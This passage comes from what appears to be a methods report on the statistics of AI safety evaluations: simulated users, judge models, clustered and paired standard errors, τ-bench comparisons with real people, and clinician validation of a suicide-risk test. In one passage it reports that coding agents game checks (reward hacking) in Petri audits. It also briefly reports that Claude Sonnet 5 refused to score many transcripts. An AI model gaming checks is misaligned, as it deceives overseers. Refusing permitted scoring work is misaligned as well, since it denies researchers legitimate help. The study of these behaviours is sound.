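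A high rank correlation is also weak evidence that the elicitation rate is accurate. A judge that scored every transcript two points above the human label could still get a perfect correlation, because the order would not change, but it would raise every 5 and 6 to the threshold of 7 or above. The team partly addressed this by sorting scores into low (1–3), medium (4–6) and high (7–10). Opus 4.1 agreed best with people in the low and high groups, and the few large disagreements showed no systematic pattern. That is reassuring about extreme cases, but the threshold lies between the medium and high groups, where borderline transcripts like the blank template would fall.

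### More scenarios or more repeats

A tester who can afford 250 conversations has to decide whether to run 250 scenarios once or fewer scenarios several times. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of an average score into a part that comes from the choice of questions and a part that comes from randomness in the answers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) makes the same split. A simulated test needs a third part for the judge. With S scenarios, R rollouts of each and J judgements of each transcript, the standard error satisfies

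SE² = V(scenario)/S + V(rollout)/(S × R) + V(judge)/(S × R × J)

Only increasing the number of scenarios reduces all three terms. Suppose scores vary between scenarios with a variance of 4, between rollouts of one scenario with a variance of 2, and between judgements of one transcript with a variance of 1. If the tester runs 50 scenarios five times each and judges every transcript once, SE² is 4/50 + 2/250 + 1/250 = 0.092, and the standard error is 0.30. If the tester instead runs 250 scenarios once each, again judging every transcript once, SE² is 7/250 = 0.028, and the standard error is 0.17.

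Unlimited rollouts of the original 50 scenarios would lower the error only to 0.28. Running 76 scenarios once each would match the precision of the first design's 250 conversations at less than a third of the cost.

Repeats are still useful when a developer cares about particular scenarios, such as the ones that caused last month's failures. Variation between scenarios then no longer adds to the standard error, so five rollouts of each of 50 scenarios give their average score with a standard error of 0.11. Only repeats can show which scenarios give different results from one run to the next. Petri Bloom averages the repeats of a scenario by default, but a tester can have it report the highest score instead. Some agent benchmarks count a task as passed only if every run succeeds.

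Repeats also make sense when scenarios are expensive to write. The most efficient number of rollouts per scenario is

R = √[(cost of a scenario ÷ cost of a rollout) × (V(rollout) + V(judge)) ÷ V(scenario)]

If a person paid $20 an hour takes an hour to write each scenario, and a rollout costs $2.29 as in the cached Fable example, the formula gives 2.6, which means two or three rollouts per scenario. When a model writes the scenarios for a few cents each, the result is well below one, so in practice each conversation gets a new scenario. A tester first needs a small pilot with repeats to estimate the variances.

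### Why 1,500 conversations were not 1,500 observations

A tester who ran 50 scenarios five times and treated the 250 scores as independent would report a standard error of about 0.17, which is 45% smaller than the true figure of 0.30. Errors of this size seem common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites 2026 work by Messing, which found that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for these calculations, warns that two tests of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

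The remedy is a *clustered* standard error, which accounts for correlation between scores in the same group. Miller found that the clustered error was three times the ordinary one in a reading-comprehension test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages.

A September 2026 study shows how this affects a Petri audit. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to predict whether a training dataset would make a model misbehave. As a practical test, they used their forecasts to remove suspect examples from ordinary chat data, then trained GPT-4.1 on the rest. For comparison, they also trained it on the full data, on a random half, and on data filtered by a simpler classifier. They audited each version with 100 seed instructions for each of 15 failure modes, a total of 1,500 conversations per version.

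The untrained GPT-4.1 had an average "concerning" score of 2.82, and the version trained on forecast-filtered data scored 2.91. When Chen and colleagues allowed for clustering by failure mode, their intervals were 2.6 to 3.3 times as wide as when they treated the 1,500 results as independent. With the wider intervals, they could not distinguish any trained version's difference from the untrained model from zero. For the forecast-filtered version, the difference was 0.09, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.40. An interval three times as wide is what a ninth of the data would give, so the 1,500 conversations carried about as much information as 140 to 220 independent ones.

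Clustering by failure mode gives a wider interval because it treats the 15 modes as a sample from a larger population. This is the right interval for a claim that one way of filtering data makes models safer in general, since that claim has to hold for failures outside the 15 modes. With only 15 clusters, even this interval may be somewhat too narrow. A developer who cared only about those 15 modes could treat them as a fixed list and report a narrower interval.

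### Running the same scenarios on both models

The forecast-filtered version scored 0.12 lower than the version trained on a random half, and the clustered interval for this difference, −0.25 to −0.01, still excluded zero. Chen and colleagues attribute the greater precision to a paired design, in which they ran the same seeds on both versions and analysed the difference seed by seed.

Pairing helps because some scenarios draw out bad behaviour from almost any model. When both models face the same scenarios, that shared difficulty largely cancels:

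Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance is large when the same scenarios are hard for both models. The table continues the earlier example, with an assumed correlation of 0.8 between the two models' scenario effects.

| Standard error of | 50 scenarios × 5 | 250 scenarios × 1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| One model's average score | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Difference between models, separate scenarios | 0.43 | 0.24 |
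| Difference between models, same scenarios | 0.24 | 0.17 |

Running both models on the same 50 scenarios gives as precise a comparison as running each model on a separate set of 250. A live simulated user reduces this advantage because the two conversations diverge after the opening message.

Pairing does not guarantee a clear answer. Chen and colleagues also paired their comparisons with the untrained model, and those intervals were more than twice as wide. The trained versions probably resembled one another more than they resembled the original, so less of the variation cancelled. The interval for the forecast-filtered version's advantage over the random half only just excludes zero, and the audit detected no advantage over the version trained on the full data. In shorter audits of up to 10 turns, the forecast-filtered version scored no better than the unfiltered one, although coverage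 in that run was uneven.

### Changing the auditor

All of these calculations hold the auditor fixed. When Gupta and colleagues gave four different auditors the same scenarios for three of the quirks, and kept the same judge, the results shifted substantially. One altered model had instructions to grow peppier as a conversation went on. Its score was about 1 point above the normal model's when GPT-5 was the auditor, and about 6 points above with the other auditors. A tester who used only GPT-5 could have repeated the experiment many times and become more confident each time that the quirk was barely there.

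Rankings of models can also change with the test's settings. The team varied the settings in a test of how much four Claude models favoured themselves when acting as neutral judges. Agreement between the rankings, measured by Kendall's W (1 means identical rankings and 0 no agreement), was 0.66 across different numbers of example transcripts and 0.63 across conversation lengths, but only 0.38 across levels of reasoning effort for the evaluating models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 remained the least biased under nearly all settings, while the order of the other three changed.

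Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (October 2026) reported in *Audit tools of the trade* how much an auditor's background material can change what it finds. They ran Petri audits of coding agents, with 20 rollouts for each combination of auditor, target, behaviour and material. The effects were largest for reward hacking, in which an agent makes a project's checks report success without doing the work.

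The choice of auditor affected the scores even before anything was added to the test. Grok 4.5's average reward-hacking score was 1.7 out of 10 (95% interval 1.1 to 2.6) when GPT-5.6 Sol was the auditor, and 4.8 (3.7 to 5.9) when the auditor was another copy of Grok 4.5. The intervals do not overlap, and more rollouts would only have measured the difference more precisely.

The team then gave the auditor a real codebase to draw on. With Grok as the auditor, Grok's own score fell from 4.8 to 1.3, and that of a second target, DeepSeek V4 Flash, fell from 3.9 to 1.8. With GPT-5.6 as the auditor, scores were already near the bottom of the scale and barely moved. Slater and colleagues suggest that the codebase may have limited the auditor's room to invent a tempting situation, or that the more realistic setting may have made the target behave better. The experiment can't distinguish between these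 explanations, and the difference matters to developers because the first would mean that the audit had become weaker.

Giving the auditor transcripts of the target's past behaviour on a related benchmark had the opposite effect. Reward-hacking scores rose for all four pairs of auditor and target, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. The transcripts came with the abstract of the benchmark's paper, and the abstract alone produced most of the increase. It describes ways of cheating on tests, so the auditor may have been getting ideas from it rather than learning the target's weak points from the transcripts. When the team switched to the differently worded reward-hacking seeds of Kissane and colleagues, transcripts no longer raised scores, but codebases still lowered them in three of the four pairs. For the other two behaviours, sycophancy and compliance with harmful requests, neither kind of material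 had a consistent effect.

Twenty rollouts per combination is a small sample, so some of the smaller differences may be noise, but a drop from 4.8 to 1.3 is too large to be noise. Slater and colleagues advise piloting a study with several auditors before settling on one.

When GPT-5.6 was the auditor in the tests of harmful compliance, its provider blocked its requests as a possible cybersecurity risk, except when it had the codebase. This left results for only one of the three conditions, so the team dropped GPT-5.6 from the analysis of this behaviour.

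A panel of three judges scored each transcript. Their agreement on the behaviour scores was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.63 and 0.75 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). On the realism of the scenarios, alpha was at most 0.15. Slater and colleagues attribute the low figure to most realism scores falling within a narrow band, which leaves little real variation for judges to agree about. That is plausible, but it also means that small differences in these realism scores carry almost no information.

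### Varying output at temperature zero

A model's output still varies in practice when a tester sets its *temperature* to zero. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks its next token, and at zero it should always pick the most probable one. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes sending an open model, Qwen3-235B, the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

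A repeated test can give different answers because servers process requests from many users in batches. The tester can't control the size of a batch, which depends on how many other people are using the service at the time. Batch size affects the order in which the server adds numbers, and because computers round as they add, a different order can change the result slightly. When two tokens are almost equally likely, that small change can affect which one the model outputs. In a conversation between two models, the difference can grow from turn to turn.

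Thinking Machines wrote replacement routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the new routines took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. Testers who run the models themselves can use this method, but most frontier models are available only through their developers' servers.

Identical output would help with debugging and strict regression checks, but it would not make a measured rate more accurate, because a thousand identical answers count as only one observation. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce variance, partly because the model may behave differently from the version people use. His other reason is that a lower temperature may not reduce the total variance. For example, a model's chance of being right might be spread evenly from 0 to 1 across a set of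 true-or-false questions. At temperature zero, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong. The total variance of a single answer is no lower than before, but all of it now comes from the choice of questions, so repeating them can't reduce it.

### When the judge changes

A test that runs for years will probably have to change judges, because providers update their models and withdraw old ones. Gupta and colleagues validated Bloom with Claude Opus 4.1 as the judge, while the examples in Petri Bloom's documentation use Claude Opus 4.6. The correlation of 0.86 was measured with the older model and the original prompts, so it isn't direct evidence about the newer model. A newer judge may well be better, but if it is stricter or more lenient, every target's rate will change when the judge does.

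Saved transcripts make a change of judge manageable. While the old and new judges are both available, the tester can have them score the same few hundred transcripts and compare the two scores for each. Having the new judge score the hand-labelled transcripts shows whether it agrees with people more closely than the old one did. The sample should include transcripts from several targets, since the change may not affect them all equally. A tester could also keep a private copy of an open-weight judge, which no provider can withdraw. Such a judge may still agree poorly with people, though, as GPT-OSS-120B's weak correlation with human labels shows.

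Changing the rubric can matter as much as changing the model. Slater and colleagues scored one set of audits twice with the same three judges, first on Petri's scale of 1 to 10 and then with the yes-or-no rubric that Kissane and colleagues had used. On the ten-point scale, supplying codebases clearly reduced reward hacking in three of the four pairs. On the yes-or-no rubric, the effect was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant, probably because a yes or no records less detail. Slater and colleagues had initially used Claude Sonnet 5 as a judge, but had to replace it because it refused to score so many of the transcripts.

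## τ-bench: simulated users compared with real people

When a simulated-user test gives a wrong rate, it is usually hard to tell whether the simulated user or the judge caused the error. This is easier with τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents in which a model plays the customer but fixed rules, not a judge model, decide whether the agent succeeded. Two research teams have also put real people in the customer's role while keeping the agent and the rules the same, so any change in the success rate comes mostly from who played the customer.

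### How τ-bench scores a conversation

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. In one, a customer wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop will do only one of these, the customer prefers whichever saves more money, but wants to hear both amounts. Only the model playing the customer (GPT-4 in the original version) receives this brief. The agent has the shop's policy, tools for looking up and changing orders, and the customer's messages.

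The agent passes if the shop's final database exactly matches the state the researchers recorded as correct and the agent's messages contain the required facts, here the amounts 54.04 and 41.64. The rest of the conversation can vary. This check works only if each brief allows a single correct outcome, so the researchers ran every retail task more than 40 times and looked for mistakes in the tasks the agent rarely solved.

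Grading by rules can still give wrong results. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent can pass after returning an item without asking the customer to confirm, even though the shop's policy requires it. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) describes a larger fault on a public leaderboard for the airline tasks. The rules run only when a conversation ends in one of the expected ways, and one agent program often ended its conversations differently. The leaderboard graded only 51% of that program's conversations, against 98% for a rival program, and counted some solved tasks as failures. Correcting this changed which program scored higher for one of the nine models run under both.

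### Succeeding every time

τ-bench also introduced a measure of consistency called pass^k. It is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent runs of the same task, averaged over tasks. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task would pass eight runs in a row only 43% of the time, since 0.9⁸ is 0.43. If a tester runs each task n times and the agent succeeds c times, the estimate is

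pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no failure. With nine successes in ten runs, there are 45 ways to choose eight runs, and nine of them leave out the failure, so the estimate for that task is 0.20. Ten successes would give 1. For an agent whose true success rate is 90%, such estimates average out to the correct 0.43, whereas raising each observed rate to the eighth power would give too high a figure on average.

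GPT-4o, the best agent in the original test, succeeded in 61% of its retail attempts. If all the tasks had been equally hard, it would have passed eight runs in a row about 2% of the time. The actual figure was just under 25%, because GPT-4o solved some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever.

The simulated customer affects pass^k too. τ-bench runs the agent at temperature 0 and the customer at temperature 1, so most of the variation between runs comes from the customer's wording. If real customers vary more than simulated ones, an agent will be less consistent with them than its pass^8 suggests.

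### 451 people in the customer's role

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customers in all 165 tasks. Three separate groups each covered every task, which gave 495 conversations with an agent based on GPT-5.2. The team then had 31 models play the same customers with the same agent.

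The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose models playing the customer. The highest rate was 77.8%, about 14 points above the rate with people, but the inflation was usually smaller. With four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users or sound human, the agent succeeded less often than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the four models' poor instruction-following rather than to realism.

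The general-purpose simulators were too cooperative. About 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and 15% of people's messages contained a polite phrase, compared with 49% of GPT-4o's. When the agent pulled up the wrong flight booking, one person repeated that it was the wrong reservation. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, apologised and suggested something else the agent could do. Simulators also tended to give their details early. The team concludes that the simulators put the agent in an "easy mode".

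There are two reasons to be cautious about that explanation. First, the rules accept only one final state of the database, so the agent fails if a person misreads the brief or settles for a sensible alternative, even if it served that person well. Participants thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the rules marked as failures. The team used GPT-5 to screen out careless role-playing, but part of the gap may still come from people straying from the script. Second, early disclosure was the most common fault among simulated customers in *UserProxyBench* (2026), but the agent's success rate was about 4 percentage points lower when it occurred. That comparison is observational, and customers may disclose more on harder tasks, but it doesn't support the idea that early details make the agent's job much easier.

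### The User-Sim Index

To summarise how closely a simulator resembles people, the team built the *User-Sim Index*, the plain average of six scores from 0 to 100. Four of them cover behaviour: style, how the customer gives information, how the customer seeks clarification, and reactions such as frustration or a change of plan. Each combines several simple measures, and each measure compares the simulator's value M with the human value H:

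score = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) ÷ (M + H)

GPT-4o's 49.0% of polite messages against people's 15.3% gives a score of 48.

The fifth score, the *expected calibration error*, compares the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people. The team sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty, took the gap between the two rates at each level, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to levels with more tasks. A low value means that the simulator predicts the agent's success with people well. The sixth score measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's.

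| Score | One group of people against another | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 26.4 |
| Information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 71.2 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 50.8 |
| Reactions | 93.5 | 87.6 | 48.9 |
| Success rates | 91.9 | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 | 72.7 |
| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 60.3 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 simulators. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was near the bottom, yet the success rates it produced matched those from real people as closely as one group of people matched another. A simulator can evidently write very differently from a person and still produce about the right success rate, so a tester who cares about the rate should look at the success-rate score rather than the index.

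The index has other weaknesses. It heavily penalises simulators for missing rare behaviours. If people ask for clarification in 0.8% of messages and a simulator never does, the simulator scores zero on that measure. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, a different team, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), planted ten faults in a simulator, such as approving broken work or pursuing the wrong goal, and tested whether existing measures detected them. The behavioural part of the index detected none. Their tasks involved building software and documents, not customer service. Their unaltered simulator also differed from real users, so a fault could accidentally make it more like them, as happened when the team cut its overlong conversations short.

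The Sim2Real team compared models' ratings of conversations with people's ratings of the same conversations. GPT-5.1 rated the agent 1.11 points higher than people did for human-likeness on a three-point scale, and 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale for willingness to use it again. Its ratings were slightly stricter than people's on whether the agent had completed the task.

Asking a simulator to act more like a person did not fix these problems. In a small 50-task trial, the team told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, hesitate, push back and show frustration. Its share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to people's 11%, but its share of uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, further from people's 6%. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

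### Customers in four countries

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) used fewer tasks and a wider range of people. They ran each retail task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then picked three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each attempted four of these 18 tasks with the same agent.

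The agent's success rate on the chosen tasks was 50% with simulated users and 45.2% with US participants. These averages are close because larger errors in opposite directions partly cancel. On the hardest tasks, where the agent had never succeeded with the simulator, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On moderate tasks, its success rate was 60% with the simulator but 39.0% with people. The calibration error was 15.1 percentage points.

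Some of the error on the hardest tasks probably comes from choosing them based on only five runs. An agent that succeeds 20% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of failing all five, so some of these tasks were likely easier than they looked. If so, any new set of customers, human or simulated, would have raised the success rate. The difficulty levels seem unstable, because 11 of the 18 tasks changed level when Seshadri and colleagues just told the simulator to be less polite. This selection effect can't easily explain the shortfall on moderate tasks, since the average across all the retail tasks was above 60%, but that level contains only three tasks.

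The simulator also predicted results better for some groups than for others. Among US participants of all ages, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of attempts by White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of attempts by Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulator's calibration errors for these groups were 11.7 and 20.3 points, respectively. The table covers the youngest participants, the only age group that the team recruited in every country.

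| Participants aged 18–34 | Calibration error (points) | Agent's success rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |

The gap in success between the two American groups was statistically significant after the team adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. It was widest among people aged 55 and over (52.1% against 33.4%), although only 22 older speakers of African American Vernacular English took part. Differences in success between countries were not significant, so the evidence of a worse fit for speakers of Indian English is weaker. Each American group had one race and one dialect, so the study can't show that dialect itself caused the gap.

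Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with the simulator. They blamed the customer alone for 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those with the simulator. The human errors may be realistic, since real customers misunderstand things too. But participants following someone else's instructions can make mistakes that customers with a real problem would not.

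Both studies found that simulators were far politer than people and that average success was somewhat too high. In both, new prompts improved some results and worsened others. The size of the error is less certain. With GPT-4o as the customer, the Sim2Real study measured a calibration error of 9.6 points, well below the other study's 15.1. It used all the tasks and set their difficulty from the average over its simulators, which should give steadier levels than five runs. It also measured an error of 8.1 points between groups of people, so even a perfect simulator would not score zero. The studies are not fully independent, because they share a benchmark and both asked people to role-play in English.

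### Getting the order right

Simulated users could still help a developer choose between models if they rank the models correctly. For example, a simulator that adds ten points to every model's score doesn't change the ranking. Neither τ-bench study can test whether simulated users rank models correctly, because people talked to only one agent in each, but other experiments have tested this.

The most favourable result for simulated users comes from *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had 530 people in 52 countries talk to four models and rank them, then had GPT-4o play each participant and do the same. The simulated users put the models in the same overall order as people did, and the estimated strengths of the models correlated at 0.98. But they predicted individual preferences poorly, picking their human counterpart's favourite 32% of the time, when guessing would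 give 25%. They also favoured whichever model came first in the prompt, ranking the first model best in 45% of trials and the last model best in 7%. The researchers had shuffled the order of the models, so this bias largely cancelled out in the overall results.

*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) compared nine assistants using 909 human conversations about maths problems and writing. The Spearman correlation between simulated users' scores and people's was 0.61 for maths and 0.55 for writing. Giving each simulator a profile of a real user raised these to 0.77 and 0.70. The profiles came from the same human conversations the simulators were trying to match, so a tester without such conversations would probably get lower correlations. A simulated conversation cost about 10 cents, compared with $5 to $7 for a human one.

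Models with similar scores are harder to rank using simulated users. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a paper on training open models, includes a test of four models on τ-bench's successor with three different simulated customers. Changing the customer moved one model's retail score from 57.0 to 80.7. The order of the four models stayed the same in one of the three domains. The same model led in retail with every customer, but once by only 0.2 points. In *EIBench* (2026), a test of how models handle people's emotions, each of two simulators favoured its own model. Their rankings correlated with a human ranking at 0.82 and 0.70.

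A simulator that favours one model is especially dangerous for rankings, and the bias may be hard to notice. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues told a simulated user to excuse one agent's mistakes, and the agents' scores and ranks shifted. None of the four existing sets of measures they tried detected the change, but their own measure, which compares the ranking with one from real users, detected it.

Simulated users can put results in the right order and still get the differences between them badly wrong. In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) repeated an earlier experiment with language models in place of its 50 participants. Each participant read the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I'm certain it's", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. The questions covered five subjects, and the openings expressed strong, moderate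 or weak certainty.

The best model's reliance rates differed from the human rates by an average of 22.5 percentage points. Its average error on the differences between subjects was 8.3 points. Wang and Hu estimate that a second group of people would have had an error of about 3.5 points, and assuming no difference between subjects gave an error of 4.6. Another model, Qwen 72B, ranked the 15 combinations of subject and certainty in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.87, but its error on the differences between subjects was 19.6 points. Its correlation is high mainly because people rely more on confident answers, and a rule based on that alone reached 0.94. The study used only open models of up to 72 billion parameters, so stronger ones might do better.

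For red-teaming, these results support using simulated users to distinguish models that differ a lot. They provide much weaker support for trusting a small difference between models, and even a correct ranking doesn't show whether a model fails in 1% of conversations or 5%.

### What carries over to red-teaming

τ-bench counts jobs done well, so its inflated success rates do not simply become understated failure rates in a red-teaming test. The direction probably depends on the failure. An agreeable user is likely to hide failures that need pressure. In the forged-letter example, a simulated student might accept the first refusal, where a desperate real one would plead or argue until the chatbot gave in.

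Kirk and colleagues found that models gave more sycophantic replies to simulated users than to people, by 0.41 points on a ten-point scale, so an agreeable simulator could overstate sycophancy on average. A more sycophantic message from the user predicted a more sycophantic reply in human conversations but a less sycophantic one in simulated conversations. A simulated test could therefore also miss how sycophancy builds up between a model and a real person.

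Simulated users also chose safer subjects. When free to pick something controversial, they tended to choose topics like universal basic income, while people raised abortion and immigration. A seed instruction can set the subject, but it does less to make the conversations varied. The conversations were most alike when the subject was emotional wellbeing, which is a concern for tests that use simulated patients.

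Telling the simulator to be difficult can also make it unrealistic. The simulated customer in the GPT-5-mini trial was twice as uncertain as a real one, and a simulator told to provoke the chatbot could exaggerate in the same way. It might threaten the chatbot, confess to fraud and ask for a forged letter in a single message. Such a conversation can still expose a weakness worth fixing, but it is poor evidence of how often the chatbot would fail with real students. Petri's realism measures may catch the oddest cases, but they test whether a conversation looks real to a model, not whether the chatbot would behave the same way with a person.

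Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons of agents, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the conclusions hold. At the prices Dou and colleagues paid, 200 human conversations would cost between $1,000 and $1,300. As in the forged-letter example, 200 conversations measure a 7% failure rate only to within about 3.5 points. That would reveal a simulator that doubled the failure rate, but not one that was off by a point or two. A failure that happens once in a thousand conversations would have an 82% chance of not appearing in any of the 200.

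## Suicide-risk and psychosis tests: the judge compared with clinicians

Mental-health testers depend heavily on simulated users because nobody can ethically recruit people in a suicidal crisis to find out whether a chatbot makes them worse. A list of prepared questions is a poor substitute because people may mention suicidal thoughts only in passing, after many messages, and a reply that is harmless once can do harm if the chatbot keeps repeating it. In *VERA-MH*, Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) considered having people pretend to be users in crisis, but rejected the idea because it raises ethical questions, costs too much and can't be automated.

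Testers can still check the judge, because clinicians can read the same transcripts and score them with the same rubric.

### How VERA-MH works

VERA-MH, developed at the mental-health company Spring Health, is an open-source test of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. Its current version has 100 *personas*, or descriptions of simulated users. Clinicians set the risk level at high for 30, medium for 30, low for 30 and none for 10, which serve as controls. Each persona also has an age, a clinical history, recent troubles and a level of *disclosure*, meaning how openly the person talks about suicidal thoughts. The developers recommend two conversations per persona, each of up to 30 turns.

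The first simulated users wrote several grammatical paragraphs at a time, described their moods between asterisks and thanked the chatbot profusely, much like the over-polite customers in τ-bench. The developers rewrote the instructions and told the simulated users to leave once the chatbot had nothing more to offer, and many conversations now end with the simulated user apparently frustrated.

The rubric has five dimensions: whether the chatbot notices possible risk, asks about it directly, guides the user to human help, stays supportive, and keeps within the proper limits of an AI. A conversation can rate on each dimension as best practice, suboptimal but with low potential for harm, high potential for harm, or not relevant. To choose a rating, the judge follows a flow chart of up to 35 narrow questions, most of them yes-or-no, which check for the most serious faults first. The first fault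 it finds settles the rating for that dimension. Belli and colleagues found that this structure made both clinicians and judges more consistent. Developers can also see which question the chatbot failed. Belli and colleagues estimate that testing one chatbot costs about $220, or $1.10 per conversation, including the judging.

### Agreement beyond chance

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) compared the judge with clinicians on an earlier version of the test, which had only ten personas. Three models each played all ten personas with each of three chatbots, giving 90 conversations. Six licensed clinicians trained on the rubric, and three of them independently rated each conversation on all five dimensions, for a total of 450 cases with three ratings each.

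All three clinicians agreed in 75% of cases, and any two of them agreed 83% of the time. Those percentages are hard to interpret alone, since two people choosing ratings at random would also agree now and then. *Cohen's kappa*, a statistic for two raters, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Bentley and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, which applies the same idea to any number of raters. Slater and colleagues used the same measure for their panel of judges. Bentley and colleagues' alpha can be reproduced from the published counts. The clinicians gave the four ratings in 34%, 31%, 24% and 12% of their answers, so two answers drawn at random would match 27.81% of the time. Pairs of clinicians matched 83.04% of the time. The formula gives (0.8304 − 0.2781) ÷ (1 − 0.2781) = 0.765, which rounds to the published 0.77. Researchers often take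 0.70 as the minimum for reliable ratings.

| Who is compared | Alpha | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Clinicians with one another | 0.77 | 0.71–0.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the clinicians' consensus | 0.82 | 0.75–0.87 |
| GPT-4o with the clinicians' consensus | 0.81 | 0.75–0.87 |
| GPT-5.2 with the clinicians' consensus | 0.78 | 0.71–0.85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with the clinicians' consensus | 0.77 | 0.70–0.84 |
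| GPT-4o as a fourth rater beside the clinicians | 0.76 | 0.71–0.81 |
| The four judges with one another | 0.78 | 0.73–0.82 |

Each judge also rated the conversations five times, and its ratings agreed at 0.92 or better. As with Bloom's judges, this shows that the ratings are repeatable but not whether they are correct.

### What it means to match the clinicians

GPT-4o's 0.81 measures agreement with the clinicians' consensus, while the clinicians' 0.77 measures agreement with each other, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The consensus is a majority vote, which filters out much of what is peculiar to one clinician, so a competent rater should agree with it more than with any single clinician. The fairer comparison treats GPT-4o as one more rater, which gives an alpha of 0.76, almost the same as for the clinicians alone. On this rubric and these conversations, the judge therefore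 agreed with the clinicians about as well as they agreed with each other. This is a good result, and many automated tests have nothing comparable.

The agreement between the judge and the clinicians is weaker evidence that the ratings are correct. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, trained together and received feedback after each batch of 30 conversations. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that a shared culture may have inflated the clinicians' agreement with one another, and all the authors reported working for the company and holding equity in it. The clinicians and the judge also used the same rubric, so a mistake in it would lead both to the same wrong ratings. More than half of the clinicians' ratings for asking about risk were "high potential for harm", nearly always because the chatbot had not established whether the user was suicidal or unsafe. If that standard is too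 strict, both the clinicians and the judge rated the chatbot too harshly. The study can't show whether it is, because it has no data on what happened to real users.

Clinicians' disagreements also limit how well anyone can validate a judge. In 113 of the 450 cases they split two to one, and a judge that sided with the minority would count as wrong even though one of the three clinicians agreed with it. The most common disagreement between two clinicians was "best practice" against "high potential for harm", partly because one answer in the rubric can move a rating from one extreme to the other.

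A good overall alpha can hide large errors in particular dimensions. Overall, GPT-4o chose "high potential for harm" in 21.8% of its ratings, close to the clinicians' 23.9%. But for keeping within the limits of an AI, GPT-4o chose it in 3.3% of ratings and the clinicians in 13.7%. Clinicians objected to a chatbot diagnosing the user in 27 of 270 ratings, while GPT-4o objected in one of 90. For guiding users to human help, GPT-4o was harsher than the clinicians, at 55.6% against 49.6%, so the errors partly cancel in the total. A developer who relied on this judge could conclude that its chatbot hardly ever oversteps its role.

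The judges also missed some serious failures. The clinicians' consensus was "high potential for harm" in 106 cases, and each of the four judges caught between 77% and 85% of them. At those rates, GPT-4o would have caught 82 to 90 of the 106. It flagged 98 cases in total, so it would have wrongly flagged 8 to 16 of the other 344, a specificity of 95% to 98%.

Those figures come from conversations chosen to contain a lot of risk, where nearly a quarter of cases were harmful. Kappa depends heavily on that share. The table shows how kappa would change as harm becomes rarer, for a judge with a fixed sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 97%.

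| Share of harmful cases | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 23.6% | 93.0% | 65.2% | 0.80 | 89% |
| 1% | 96.8% | 95.3% | 0.32 | 21% |
| 0.1% | 97.0% | 96.8% | 0.05 | 3% |

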